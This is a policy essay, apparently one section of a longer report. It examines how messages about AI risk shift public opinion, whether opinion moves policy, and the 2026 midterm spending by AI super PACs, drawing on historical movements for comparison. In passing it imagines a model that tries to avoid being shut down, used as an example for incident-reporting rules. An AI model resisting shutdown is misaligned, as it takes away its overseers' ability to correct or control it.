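Polls give some support to the other side. Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that people rated "replacement" and "extinction" as top reasons not to develop advanced AI. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, which suggests that most of them don't find the idea of losing control ridiculous. However, both organizations favor strict rules on advanced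 AI, and both asked people to react to ideas they had been given. In the October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, far more Americans saw a high risk of mass job loss than of extinction, so Trippenbach and colleagues seem to be right that job loss is the more common fear.

People's actual behavior fits their theory less well. PauseAI gained its wave of volunteers when Jacob Coxon was warning of extinction, not when companies were announcing job cuts. The volunteers were a tiny and unusual group, and other news that month may also have affected them. Still, a campaign that needs a few hundred committed volunteers may do well with a message that would bore or repel most voters.

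The break-in at Hugging Face may also have changed which messages work. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which liberals and conservatives turned a dial to show how they felt about a script as they listened. In July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, and was fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. For the August groups, the consultants replaced the warnings with the story of the break-in. Most participants had never heard about it, and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible.

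The consultants also changed the script in two other ways. They admitted that AI risk sounded like a Hollywood film, and they replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users had not believed about themselves, with the claim that it is dehumanizing. The improvement may not be entirely due to Hugging Face, and Engagious gives no figures for its size. Even so, the result fits the idea that people need something they can picture. When Trippenbach and colleagues ran their test in October 2025, campaigners had no such event to describe.

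Engagious also found that people supported the six policies in its first script whether or not they feared a catastrophe. The August version proposed that the government test AI systems for risks, and that companies report dangerous incidents and be able to turn a system off in a crisis. If the finding holds in larger samples, campaigners could win support for such rules without first persuading anyone that AI might end humanity. Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general, and some liberals doubted that the government would enforce the rules properly.

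If activists talk only about everyday harms, politicians may fix only those. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about chatbots and suicide will lead to independent audits and safety testing, which would also help with catastrophic risks. They admit that it could lead to age limits on chatbots instead. Engagious suggests a compromise, with a script that starts with jobs and children, moves on to Hugging Face and only then raises catastrophe. Nobody has yet tested that order against the reverse.

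### What people conclude when they have time

Campaign messages are brief and one-sided. In a *Deliberative Poll*, by contrast, researchers ask a representative group of people for their views, give them balanced briefing papers, let them discuss the subject in small groups and question experts, and then ask for their views again. If the public mainly lacks the time to study AI, as Downs's theory suggests, these polls show what people might think if they had it.

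Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a November 2025 forum in which 503 people from the United States and India discussed AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a person's behalf. Participants favored using agents for low-risk tasks but were wary of medical and financial ones. In discussion, they were open to these riskier uses if there were safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before an agent completes an action. They also thought the public needed a better understanding of agents. The lab worked with companies including Meta and Microsoft, and academics and nonprofit groups checked the briefing papers for balance. The lab's announcement gives no before-and-after figures, so it doesn't show how many people changed their minds.

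Other deliberations have more clearly shifted opinion in favor of AI. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* summarizes an experiment with a control group, by Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues, in which participants became more supportive of using AI in decision-making after learning about particular cases. Arnesen, Tai and Serban write in *Deliberation and AI Optimism* that earlier research had also shown that Deliberative Polling can make people more optimistic about AI. Their work uses a poll that the Stanford lab held with Meta in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States.

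So an hour with Soares made people more afraid, and a balanced forum on practical uses of AI made them more comfortable. These findings are compatible, since Dana could reasonably want AI to help process benefit claims and also want governments to ban superintelligence. But they show that people's reactions depend on what they learn about, contrary to a common belief among campaigners that anyone who learns more about AI will become more alarmed.

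The forums dealt with AI as a product or a tool for making decisions. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes another, held in October 2025, in which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed a Colorado law on algorithms used in areas such as employment, healthcare and housing. None of the forums covered whether companies should build systems that humans might be unable to control. A forum on that question would be a good test of the activists' case, because the experts who disagree with them would also speak. Pull the Plug and other supporters of binding citizens' assemblies would have to accept that an assembly's members might decide against them.

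### How long the effect lasts

The Observatory, Hoes and Gilardi, Hou and colleagues, and Kestin and Soares all measured people's views soon after the message and did not measure them again weeks later. The best evidence on how views change after that comes from research on other political subjects.

The effects of television advertising can fade very quickly. In 2006 Alan Gerber and colleagues randomized when and where ads for the governor of Texas appeared during his reelection campaign. The ads raised his support considerably in the week they ran, but the effect had almost disappeared a week or two later. The effects of newspaper opinion pieces last longer. Alexander Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby (2018) gave people articles on subjects such as tax and transport. About half of the initial effect remained after ten days, and it declined little more by the end of a month. David Broockman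 and Joshua Kalla (2016) found that a ten-minute doorstep conversation, in which canvassers listened as well as talked, reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months.

The Harvard lecture's average effect of six percentage points would have shrunk to about three within a month if it faded as the effect of the opinion pieces did, and would have disappeared if it faded like that of the Texas ads. The effect of a long conversation with a chance to ask questions seems more likely to last than that of an advertisement, but this is a guess until somebody contacts the audience again.

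Election campaigns are a discouraging comparison. Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments on visits, calls, letters and advertising in the United States, and their best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero. Some contact early in the campaign changed people's minds when researchers measured the effect immediately, but the effect had disappeared by election day. Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020) ran 59 experiments with about 34,000 people, mostly using ads from the 2016 presidential campaign. The average ad changed people's opinion of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale.

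Hoes and Gilardi's headlines moved people's rating of AI about five times as much on a scale of the same length. The comparison is rough, but the difference makes sense. By autumn 2016, Americans had heard about Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton for months and could rely on their party. Few people have firm views on advanced AI, and many trust neither party on it. Kalla and Broockman also found that campaigns persuaded people in primaries and ballot measure votes, where party labels help voters less. Their estimate of zero is therefore probably too low for AI, at least until the parties take opposing sides.

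Loosely held views are also easy to reverse. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) gave a representative sample of 2,142 Americans either positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages made people more optimistic and less supportive of regulation. An AI company can afford to repeat such messages far more often than an activist group can repeat its own. But optimistic messages do not always persuade people. Engagious also tested a script promising that AI would improve health and the economy, and participants in its groups disbelieved many of the claims.

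### From changed opinion to action

In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, people read a three-minute article on superintelligence, and 56% said they had become moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. But people are poor judges of how much a text has changed their minds. Politicians also wouldn't notice greater worry about AI until people acted on it, for example by calling a senator's office, which takes more time and nerve than reporting support in a study.

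In other fields, psychologists have measured the gap between intending to act and acting. Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran (2006) combined 47 experiments that had strengthened people's intentions to do things such as exercise or use condoms. Intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations, a fairly large change, while behavior changed by 0.36. These were mostly personal habits that people could expect to benefit from themselves. The gap may well be wider for political action, where a person gets the same safety whether or not they act.

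Trippenbach and colleagues list the climate change film *An Inconvenient Truth* among the documentaries that mobilized the public, and cite a study of it by the psychologist Jessica Nolan. She found that people who watched it knew more, cared more and were more willing to reduce their emissions, but a month later their willingness had not necessarily turned into action.

Researchers have hardly begun to measure whether messages about AI risk lead people to act. Hoes and Gilardi recorded whether participants would sign a petition for responsible AI development, but the main text of their article reports only participants' views of the risks. None of the AI studies described so far shows that a message led people to give money, attend a meeting, change their vote, or give AI more priority relative to prices or healthcare.

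An activist group could cheaply test part of the claim that everyday harms mobilize people better than extinction. It could randomly split 20,000 people who have never contacted it into three groups, then send one an article about extinction, another an article about jobs, and the third nothing. A month later it could ask all three which issues matter most to them, without mentioning AI first, and count how many in each group had written to a representative or come to an event. Very few people would act, perhaps a few dozen, so the group would need a sample at least this large to detect a difference between the articles' effects. Until somebody does this, the claim is a reasonable guess about the general public, supported mainly by what people say would motivate them.

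## Whether public opinion changes policy

A campaign could persuade millions of people to worry about AI and still fail to change policy if governments ignore what they want. Political scientists have studied for decades how closely laws follow public opinion, and they still disagree about how much influence ordinary voters have. They agree more, though not completely, that politicians pay closer attention to public opinion on issues voters care about.

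### Matching polls to laws

To study whether public opinion changes policy, researchers usually take old poll questions about proposed changes, such as a higher minimum wage, note how many people favored each one, and check whether the government made the change within a few years. Across hundreds of proposals, they can see whether popular ones became law more often. In 1983 Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro looked at cases in which American opinion had shifted and policy had then changed. Policy moved in the same direction as opinion about two thirds of the time, compared with the half expected by chance.

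Voters may not have caused that match, since they may want the same thing as rich donors or lobbyists. Page and Martin Gilens tried to separate these influences in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They used 1,779 questions from national surveys between 1981 and 2002, each asking whether people favored a particular policy change. For each question, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and among people at the 90th percentile of income. They also recorded which powerful interest groups supported or opposed the change, and whether it happened within four years.

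The figures below, which Bashir (2015) reprints, measure how strongly each group's preferences predicted policy. For the first column, Gilens and Page considered one group at a time. For the second, they used a statistical model to estimate each group's influence while holding the other two groups' preferences constant.

| Whose preferences | Considered alone | Considered together |
|---|---|---|
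| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| The rich | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

In Gilens and Page's model, average citizens appear to influence policy until the other groups are included, and then their influence almost vanishes. They concluded that ordinary Americans got what they wanted mainly when the rich wanted it too. Several newspapers reported that the United States was an oligarchy, a word Gilens and Page had not used for their findings.

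In the same data, when at least 80% of middle-income Americans favored a change, the government made it 47% of the time. The figure for the rich was only slightly higher, at 52%. If AI policy followed the same pattern, the independent safety standards that 86% of Americans wanted in September 2026 would have roughly an even chance of becoming law within four years.

### The rich and the middle class

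Critics of Gilens and Page point out that the rich and the middle class usually want the same things. *When do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) examined the same 1,779 proposals and found that majorities of both groups took the same side on about 90% of them. On the remaining 185, the rich got their way 98 times (53%) and the middle class 87 times (47%), a gap small enough to be chance.

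The totals are close, but in 67 of the middle class's 87 wins, the rich favored a proposal and the government didn't adopt it. American institutions make it hard to pass anything, so many of those proposals might have failed whatever the middle class thought. The government adopted 37% of the changes that the rich wanted and the middle class didn't, compared with 26% of those that the middle class wanted and the rich didn't. If wealthy Americans turn out to oppose new AI laws, the 26% figure is the more relevant one for people who want them.

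Bashir also argued that the statistical model was unreliable. The preferences of the middle class and the rich are so similar that it may be hard to estimate each group's influence separately. He created thousands of artificial datasets in which the middle class had a little over half as much influence as the rich, and applied Gilens and Page's method to them. In more than a fifth of the trials, the method wrongly showed the middle class as having almost no influence.

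Gilens replied in 2016 that this result came from how Bashir built his simulation. Bashir discarded about 95% of his artificial datasets, keeping those that resembled the real data in certain respects, and in those the middle class happened to look weak. He also simplified the outcomes in a way that reduced the influence he meant to build in. Without those two steps, the method made the mistake in fewer than 1% of trials. Gilens seems to have the stronger argument. But the count of 185 disputes, which Bashir and Branham's group both report, does not depend on the simulation.

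In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, Enns offers a way to reconcile the two sides. Even when the rich and the middle class support a policy to different degrees, the proposals most popular with one group tend to be the most popular with the other. Policy therefore ends up about where it would if politicians represented the middle class and ignored the rich, so it is hard to tell from the laws alone which group they serve.

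According to Bashir, the three influences in the model together account for less than 10% of the variation in what the government did. The government still made 23% of the changes that neither the rich nor the middle class favored.

Wealthy people also differ from companies. Eight of the changes that the rich won over the middle class's objections were liberal ones, and the rich also got wider access to an abortion pill, which most middle-income Americans opposed. For AI, Gilens and Page's result on interest groups may be more useful. Business groups had more total influence than mass-membership groups such as labor unions, but mainly because there were more of them. Individual groups of each kind had roughly equal influence. This is only partly encouraging for activists, because the membership groups in the data included very large ones such as the National Rifle Association, and PauseAI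 is far smaller.

### What changes when voters are watching

An average across 1,779 proposals combines tax cuts that led the news for months with changes few people had heard of. In 2003 the sociologist Paul Burstein reviewed published research on opinion and policy and concluded that public opinion has a substantial effect, which grows as an issue becomes more salient. The effect remained strong in studies that also accounted for interest groups and parties. But he warned that it was unclear how far these results applied beyond the issues and places researchers had chosen to study.

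Pollsters mostly ask about subjects already in the news. If politicians follow opinion most closely on those subjects, any study that starts from polls will make governments look more responsive than they are. Burstein discusses this problem as a form of sampling bias in *American Public Opinion, Advocacy, and Policy in Congress*.

Other evidence goes against the idea that policy follows public opinion more closely on salient issues. A summary of *Democracy's Denominator* describes an analysis that started from hundreds of issues on the American national agenda between 1947 and 2000, rather than from polls. The analysis found little or no relationship between opinion and policy overall, and a negative one on the issues that attracted the most media attention. One possible explanation is that an issue can stay in the news because the government hasn't done what people want, while issues that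 politicians settle quickly drop out of the headlines. Even so, the finding is a reason not to assume that Burstein's conclusion always holds.

Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2010) describes how companies benefit when voters pay little attention to an issue. Culpepper studied how France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands regulated hostile takeovers, in which an outsider buys a company against its managers' wishes. Few voters cared about the subject, and managers usually got the rules they wanted, largely because politicians and journalists relied on their expertise. Culpepper called this *quiet politics*. Executive pay, by contrast, made voters angry, and managers found it much harder to control what politicians did about it.

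Much of AI policy is a good candidate for quiet politics. Suppose a legislature is deciding how soon a company must report that a model tried to avoid being shut down. Few voters would notice if the deadline were 30 days instead of three, and the company's engineers know far more than the legislators about what is feasible.

If Burstein and Culpepper are right, salience may affect policy more than understanding does. A senator who expects to win her next election by two percentage points could safely ignore voters who can explain how an AI system might escape control but wouldn't change their vote over it, even if they made up her whole electorate. But her lead would disappear if 1% of voters switched to her opponent over AI, even if none of them could explain the risk.

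How well angry voters understand an issue affects the policy they get. A senator could satisfy people who don't know what a safety audit involves by passing a weak law with an impressive name. Even when a law is widely debated, the clause that determines whether it works can get little public attention.

### Four decisions on AI

American politicians have made few major decisions on advanced AI. Four well-known ones give a rough indication of whether the public gets its way more often when it is paying attention, though they are not a random sample.

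In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which both houses of the legislature had passed by large margins. State senator Scott Wiener's bill would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to guard against catastrophic harm and be able to shut their models down. Newsom objected that it targeted the largest models instead of the riskiest uses.

Polls of Californians on the bill gave very different results depending on who commissioned them. The AI Policy Institute, which favors strict rules, found 59% to 70% support in a series of polls. A poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28%, but its question included a warning that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines. The wide gap suggests that most people were learning about the bill from the pollster. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture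 capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House of Representatives. AI safety groups, the actors' union and Elon Musk supported it. Newsom could not run for a third term as governor, so even angry voters would have had little chance to punish him.

The veto therefore fits quiet politics fairly well, but the Senate's vote on state AI laws doesn't. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a tax and spending bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause. Voters opposed the ban by about three to one in a poll for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, so the outcome matched public opinion. Yet few people were probably following the issue, because most coverage of the bill concerned taxes and cuts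 to Medicaid, the health program for people on low incomes.

Large technology companies and investors had lobbied for the ban, but its opponents were also powerful, and included Republican governors, state attorneys general from both parties, child safety groups and musicians worried about AI copies of their voices. The governors and attorneys general did not want to lose their authority, whatever voters thought. Opponents also only had to block a proposal. The lopsided vote exaggerates their strength, since a compromise had collapsed the night before and even the ban's leading supporter in the Senate then voted to remove it. In December 2025 President Trump pursued the same goal again through an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

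States kept passing such laws. In September 2025, Newsom signed Wiener's SB 53, a successor to SB 1047. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but does not require them to be able to shut a model down. In December, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed state legislator Alex Bores's RAISE Act after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law and lowered the maximum fines. New York finalized the amended text in 2026.

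Polls don't suggest that AI became much more important to Californian voters in the year between Newsom's veto and his signature. The bill changed more. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and SB 53 followed much of their report. Anthropic endorsed the new bill, while industry associations still opposed it. The public got part of what it had said it wanted, but probably because of expert advice and a split in the industry, not because voters had started following the issue.

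The most prominent state and local decisions of 2026 were about data centers, and voters got what they wanted almost every time they had a direct say. This is the best support in AI politics for the theory that the public has more influence over policy when an issue gets more attention, although it concerns buildings rather than AI models.

The last of the four cases is the accord that Trump signed at the White House on September 29, 2026 with six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It covers internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press called it an agreement to "self-police" in its headline, and no court can enforce it. People were probably paying more attention than in any of the earlier cases, judging by how many said they had followed the news about a slowdown. A large majority wanted companies to meet safety standards. OpenAI had asked for mandatory national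 rules that month, so not all of the industry had lobbied for a voluntary agreement. Trump himself had resisted regulation.

A politician who knows that voters are worried about AI but doubts that they will vote on it might choose a voluntary accord, because he has a reason to be seen doing something but little reason to impose costs. Or perhaps Trump's fear of falling behind China would have ruled out a binding law even if voters had cared more about AI. The case doesn't show which explanation is right.

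Divisions among powerful groups seem to explain these four outcomes at least as well as salience does. The managers Culpepper studied were largely united. The AI industry was split over SB 53, and on the proposed ban it faced governors defending their own powers. An activist group may therefore gain more from one company or governor changing sides than from a rise of a few points in a poll, although four cases are too few to establish this.

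### Political spending on AI in 2026

AI companies and investors also tried to influence policy by helping to choose legislators. They mainly used *super PACs*, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

Two networks dominated. Leading the Future, which Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund, wants light national regulation. Public First, which received money from Anthropic, wants stricter rules. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the following totals.

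| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Amount spent | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates who won | 41, with two races undecided | 10 |

Public First's co-founder, Brad Carson, called the result "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", although his opponents had won 85% of their races and his own side 59%. Neither percentage is strong evidence of influence. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, and a committee that backed only such candidates could win nearly every race without changing any result.

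The industry's record looks much worse in close races. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. Given the totals above, that can hardly include all the safe seats. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side with crypto and AI money lost nine of the twelve competitive races that had a result by the morning after the election. The committees had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side, though much of this was probably crypto money. The Intercept analyzed official records and found that by late October the two biggest AI networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races, according to HR NEWS (2026) in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*.

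The AI-linked committees' most embarrassing loss was in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reports that two committees supported Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate. She got 46.5% of the vote, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Her defeat doesn't show that AI money repelled voters. Republicans lost in many places that year, including Texas, where Elon Musk spent roughly $224 million. The committees may also have backed Graham because she was already struggling, which would make their money look harmful even if it gained her votes.

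Leading the Future concentrated on primaries, where it expected advertising to do more to make candidates known. This is consistent with experiments showing that campaigns persuade more people when voters can't rely on party labels. UA.News reports that the group spent $27.4 million on primaries, including $8 million against Alex Bores, who was running for Congress in Manhattan. Bores lost in June, although Public First spent $15 million on his behalf, according to NDTV Profit. Many people took his loss as proof that the industry could punish a legislator for regulating it. But the side with almost twice as much money lost, so either the attacks were unusually effective or something other than advertising decided the race.

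The victory over Bores also had drawbacks for Leading the Future. It energized AI safety advocates, and Brockman backed out of a planned $25 million donation after many OpenAI employees objected. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that AI super PACs changed their tactics in response to hostility from both parties. Guardrails Alliance, which opposes candidates backed by the AI industry, used similar methods, spending more than $1 million on campaigns against Jimmy Gomez of California and Aaron Flint of Montana, who both lost.

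Even a winning candidate may not do what a donor wants. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and came out for the kind of state AI rules its funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the main beneficiaries of its spending, called for federal guardrails. Wiener and Colorado's Manny Rutinel, two of the best-known state legislators on AI, won seats in Congress with Public First's help, but they had supported regulation long before anyone spent money on their behalf.

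To measure what the money achieved, researchers would have to compare similar races with and without it, or find out whether legislators voted differently afterwards. The effect on legislators may be larger than the effect on elections. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, told WIRED that Leading the Future had tried to "intimidate" legislators into keeping away from AI safety. If that worked, the main evidence would be bills that nobody introduced, which election results don't show.

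Blocking a law also takes fewer allies than passing one. A federal bill has to get through both houses of Congress and avoid a veto. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, pointed out after the election that AI regulation would need 60 votes in the Senate. A lobby could lose most of the close races and still find the 41 senators it needed to block a bill.

### How politicians read the public

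Politicians can only respond to what they think voters want, so those who misjudge their voters can try to represent them and fail. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron (2018) surveyed thousands of state politicians and found that those from both parties believed their constituents were more conservative than they were.

Congressional staff seem to have judged fairly accurately how little AI mattered to voters. In April 2026, Punchbowl News, an outlet that covers Congress, asked senior staff which three issues would matter most to Americans in the midterms. Only 6% chose AI or data centers (7% of Democratic staff and 5% of Republican staff), while 93% chose inflation and the cost of living and 74% chose the economy. AI came just ahead of voting rights and protecting democracy.

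The survey measures what staff believed about voters, not what they thought of AI themselves. An aide could be very afraid of superintelligence and still leave it out, because there was room for only three issues, and rising prices and the economy took two of those places. As in Pew's survey of voters, some concern about AI may also have been counted under other issues, such as energy, which 14% chose. Still, if an activist had told one of these aides in April that voters were demanding action on AI, the aide probably wouldn't have believed it, and Pew's results that July suggest this doubt would have been reasonable.

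The election gave politicians a reason to reconsider, though it is unclear whether they should have. Democrats won control of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that opposition to data centers helped shape key races. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes the result as a warning to politicians who side with the AI industry, and quotes Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who leads the progressives in the House, calling it an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake". But winners have an interest in presenting a victory as a mandate for what they already wanted to do, and the analysis of Democrats' advertising gives little support to this reading of the result.

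Politicians may change policy even if they misread why an election turned out as it did. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would now be much more afraid of opposing voters on AI than of the industry's money. If he is right, the new Congress may act on AI even if the issue did not decide any race. But the fear could fade quickly if no incumbent loses a seat over AI in 2028.

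Politicians' remarks after the election suggest that political discussion of AI may be broadening. In his victory speech after easily winning reelection, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia complained of technology billionaires who build bunkers while warning that AI could cause human extinction. Most of his colleagues' promises, though, concerned data centers, jobs and the power of large companies.

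## How earlier movements dealt with low public understanding

People on every side of the AI debate use history to support their plans. Those who want to work with officials cite biological weapons and asteroids, which governments dealt with when few voters were paying attention. Advocates of a mass movement cite the campaign against slavery or the climate protests. Historians' accounts of these cases are usually more complicated than activists' versions.

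### Biological weapons and asteroids

In November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. Few Americans knew much about them, since most of the program was secret. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had learned about the program in 1963 while advising the government's arms control agency. He spent six years arguing against it to officials, including Henry Kissinger, a Harvard colleague who became Nixon's national security adviser. About 5,000 scientists also signed a petition. A treaty banning biological weapons opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975.

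Meselson had some help from public anger. In 1968 thousands of sheep died near an Army testing ground in Utah after a nerve gas test, and critics of the Vietnam War were attacking the use of tear gas and herbicides there. The United States also had little to lose by giving up biological weapons. Jonathan Tucker's history of the decision, *A Farewell to Germs* (2002), explains that Nixon's advisers doubted their military value and worried that poorer countries would copy them. Few people in government or industry think they could easily do without frontier AI models.

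The treaty had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own program, which employed tens of thousands of people. More public attention in the West probably wouldn't have stopped this, but the case is a reason to doubt agreements that nobody can check.

Asteroid monitoring is a better example of specialists succeeding on their own. In 1980, scientists proposed that an impact had killed the dinosaurs, and astronomers began asking for money to look for large objects that might hit the Earth. Congress took more interest after fragments of a comet struck Jupiter in 1994. In 1998, NASA set a goal of finding 90% of nearby asteroids at least a kilometer wide within ten years, and it met that goal a couple of years late. No mass movement demanded the search, although two Hollywood films about impacts came out in 1998.

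The asteroid search cost about $4 million a year in the 2000s, and it cost no industry money. In 2005 Congress set a harder goal of finding 90% of asteroids at least 140 meters wide by 2020, but astronomers had found fewer than half by the deadline. Officials will apparently deal with an obscure risk without public pressure if doing so is cheap, but they may not hurry when it costs more.

### The ozone layer and the slave trade

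Campaigners against ozone depletion had to fight the industry that produced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. Many Americans stopped buying the sprays, and the United States banned most of them in 1978. In 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later, two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required them to halve their use of CFCs and later to end it.

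The public never understood the chemistry of ozone depletion very well. When Ann Bostrom and colleagues interviewed Americans about global warming in the early 1990s, many confused it with the hole in the ozone layer. The sociologist Sheldon Ungar argued that people responded to the ozone problem because they could picture it as a hole in a shield that let in dangerous rays. People who pictured it this way knew roughly what was wrong and which spray cans not to buy.

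Diplomats and scientists negotiated the treaty, with little street protest. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had fought regulation for years but supported international limits in 1986, partly because it expected to sell substitutes. American government economists also calculated that the treaty's benefits far exceeded its costs. Public concern made the sprays unprofitable and gave politicians a reason to act, but it is hard to say whether that concern would have been enough if DuPont had kept fighting.

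The British campaign against the slave trade relied much more on the public. Twelve men, most of them Quakers, founded its London committee in 1787. Most Britons had never seen the trade, so the committee explained it with survivors' testimony and a diagram of a slave ship with hundreds of people packed into its hold. People needed no technical knowledge to see what was wrong with it. By 1792, about 390,000 people in a country of some ten million had signed petitions.

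Joseph Miller of PauseAI told Transformer that the abolitionists changed the public's mind "very quickly", and the petitions support this. Parliament moved much more slowly. The House of Commons voted for gradual abolition in 1792, but the House of Lords stalled, and the French Revolution then made popular movements look dangerous. The breakthrough was a bill drafted in 1806 by the lawyer James Stephen to stop British ships from supplying slaves to foreign colonies. Its supporters presented it as a way to hurt France in wartime and said little about morality. The bill ended a large part of the trade, and Parliament banned the rest in 1807.

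Slavery itself continued in the British colonies. In 1833, after a large revolt by enslaved people in Jamaica and petitions with more than a million signatures, Parliament passed a law to end it. Former slaves still had to work for their owners as "apprentices" until 1838. The government paid the owners £20 million, about 40% of its annual spending, and paid nothing to the people they had enslaved.

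Historians disagree about why Britain abolished the slave trade. In 1944 Eric Williams argued that slavery was becoming less valuable to the British economy. Seymour Drescher replied in 1977 that the trade was still profitable when Parliament banned it, which would give the campaigners more credit. Most later historians agree with Drescher on the economics. If he is right, abolition is the best evidence that a mass movement can impose a large cost on a powerful industry. But the public campaign had faded by the time the first law passed, and a well-placed lawyer had to find a bill that reluctant members of Parliament would support.

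### The nuclear freeze and climate change

The campaign for a nuclear freeze may be the closest precedent for PauseAI, because it asked two rivals to stop a technological race. In 1980, the American researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union halt the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. She kept the proposal simple so that people could support it without being experts. About a million people rallied in New York in June 1982, and that year voters approved a freeze in nine of the ten states that held referendums on it.

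Support for the nuclear freeze did not depend on knowing much about nuclear policy. Daniel Yankelovich and John Doble reported in 1984 that about eight in ten Americans thought their government would use nuclear weapons only if an enemy used them first, but the government had always refused to promise this.

The freeze never happened. The House of Representatives passed a nonbinding resolution supporting it in May 1983, but three weeks later voted to release money for a new nuclear missile. The following year Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states against a candidate who supported it. Many voters apparently favored the freeze but didn't care enough about it to change their vote.

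In 1987, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to eliminate a whole class of missiles. The historian Lawrence Wittner gives the peace movement much of the credit, because it pushed Reagan towards negotiation. Others give more credit to Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985 and wanted to spend less on weapons. The movement probably made talks more attractive to Reagan, but it would have achieved much less if the Soviet Union had chosen another leader.

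Some writers on AI also recommend the climate movement as a model. Transformer quotes Erik Hoel, who summed up its methods in 2023 as "panic, lobbying, and outrage". The movement has won attention, but the parties in the United States also moved apart on the issue. In 1997, about half of Democrats and half of Republicans told Gallup that the effects of global warming had begun. By 2008, about three quarters of Democrats and two fifths of Republicans said so. Congress passed its largest climate law in 2022 with no Republican votes, and Republicans repealed much of it three years later.

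Fossil fuel companies paid for campaigns to cast doubt on climate science, and party leaders took opposing sides. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula concluded in 2021 that many Republican voters had turned against the science in reaction to the Democratic politicians they saw promoting it in the news. Felix de Simone, an organizer at PauseAI's American branch and a former environmental campaigner, told Transformer that his movement had to avoid this outcome "at all costs", but how to do so is less clear. Merkley and Stecula's conclusion suggests that the problem was who spoke for the cause, not how many people had heard of it.

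Climate change got plenty of public attention in Britain, with less division. Only a handful of members of Parliament voted against the Climate Change Act of 2008. The consensus has since weakened, and the Conservatives have abandoned the plan to phase out new petrol and diesel cars by 2035. Public attention doesn't always split voters by party, but a movement can't count on keeping both parties' support.

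### Cage-free eggs

Campaigners for farm animals have won changes with far fewer people. In 2015, more than 90% of American hens lived in small wire cages. Animal welfare groups asked restaurant chains and supermarkets to promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens by a certain date. If a company refused, they ran advertisements, held small protests and contacted its executives until it gave in. More than 200 American companies made the promise in 2015 and 2016, and by 2024 about 40% of hens lived without cages.

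Shoppers understood very little about how hens lived. In a 2017 survey by the Sentience Institute, a research group, 75% of American adults said they usually bought products from animals that had been treated humanely, although the institute estimated that 99% of farmed animals lived on factory farms. Campaigners could succeed without correcting this mistake, as long as the public disliked cruelty and companies preferred paying slightly more for eggs to being publicly associated with cages.

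Voters in California and Massachusetts also approved laws against cages for farm animals by wide margins, which helped hold companies to their promises. AI activists could use similar campaigns for demands that cost companies little, such as publishing a safety test. A company would probably withstand a long advertising campaign before it agreed to stop training the product its investors are paying for.

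### Disruptive protest and the radical flank effect

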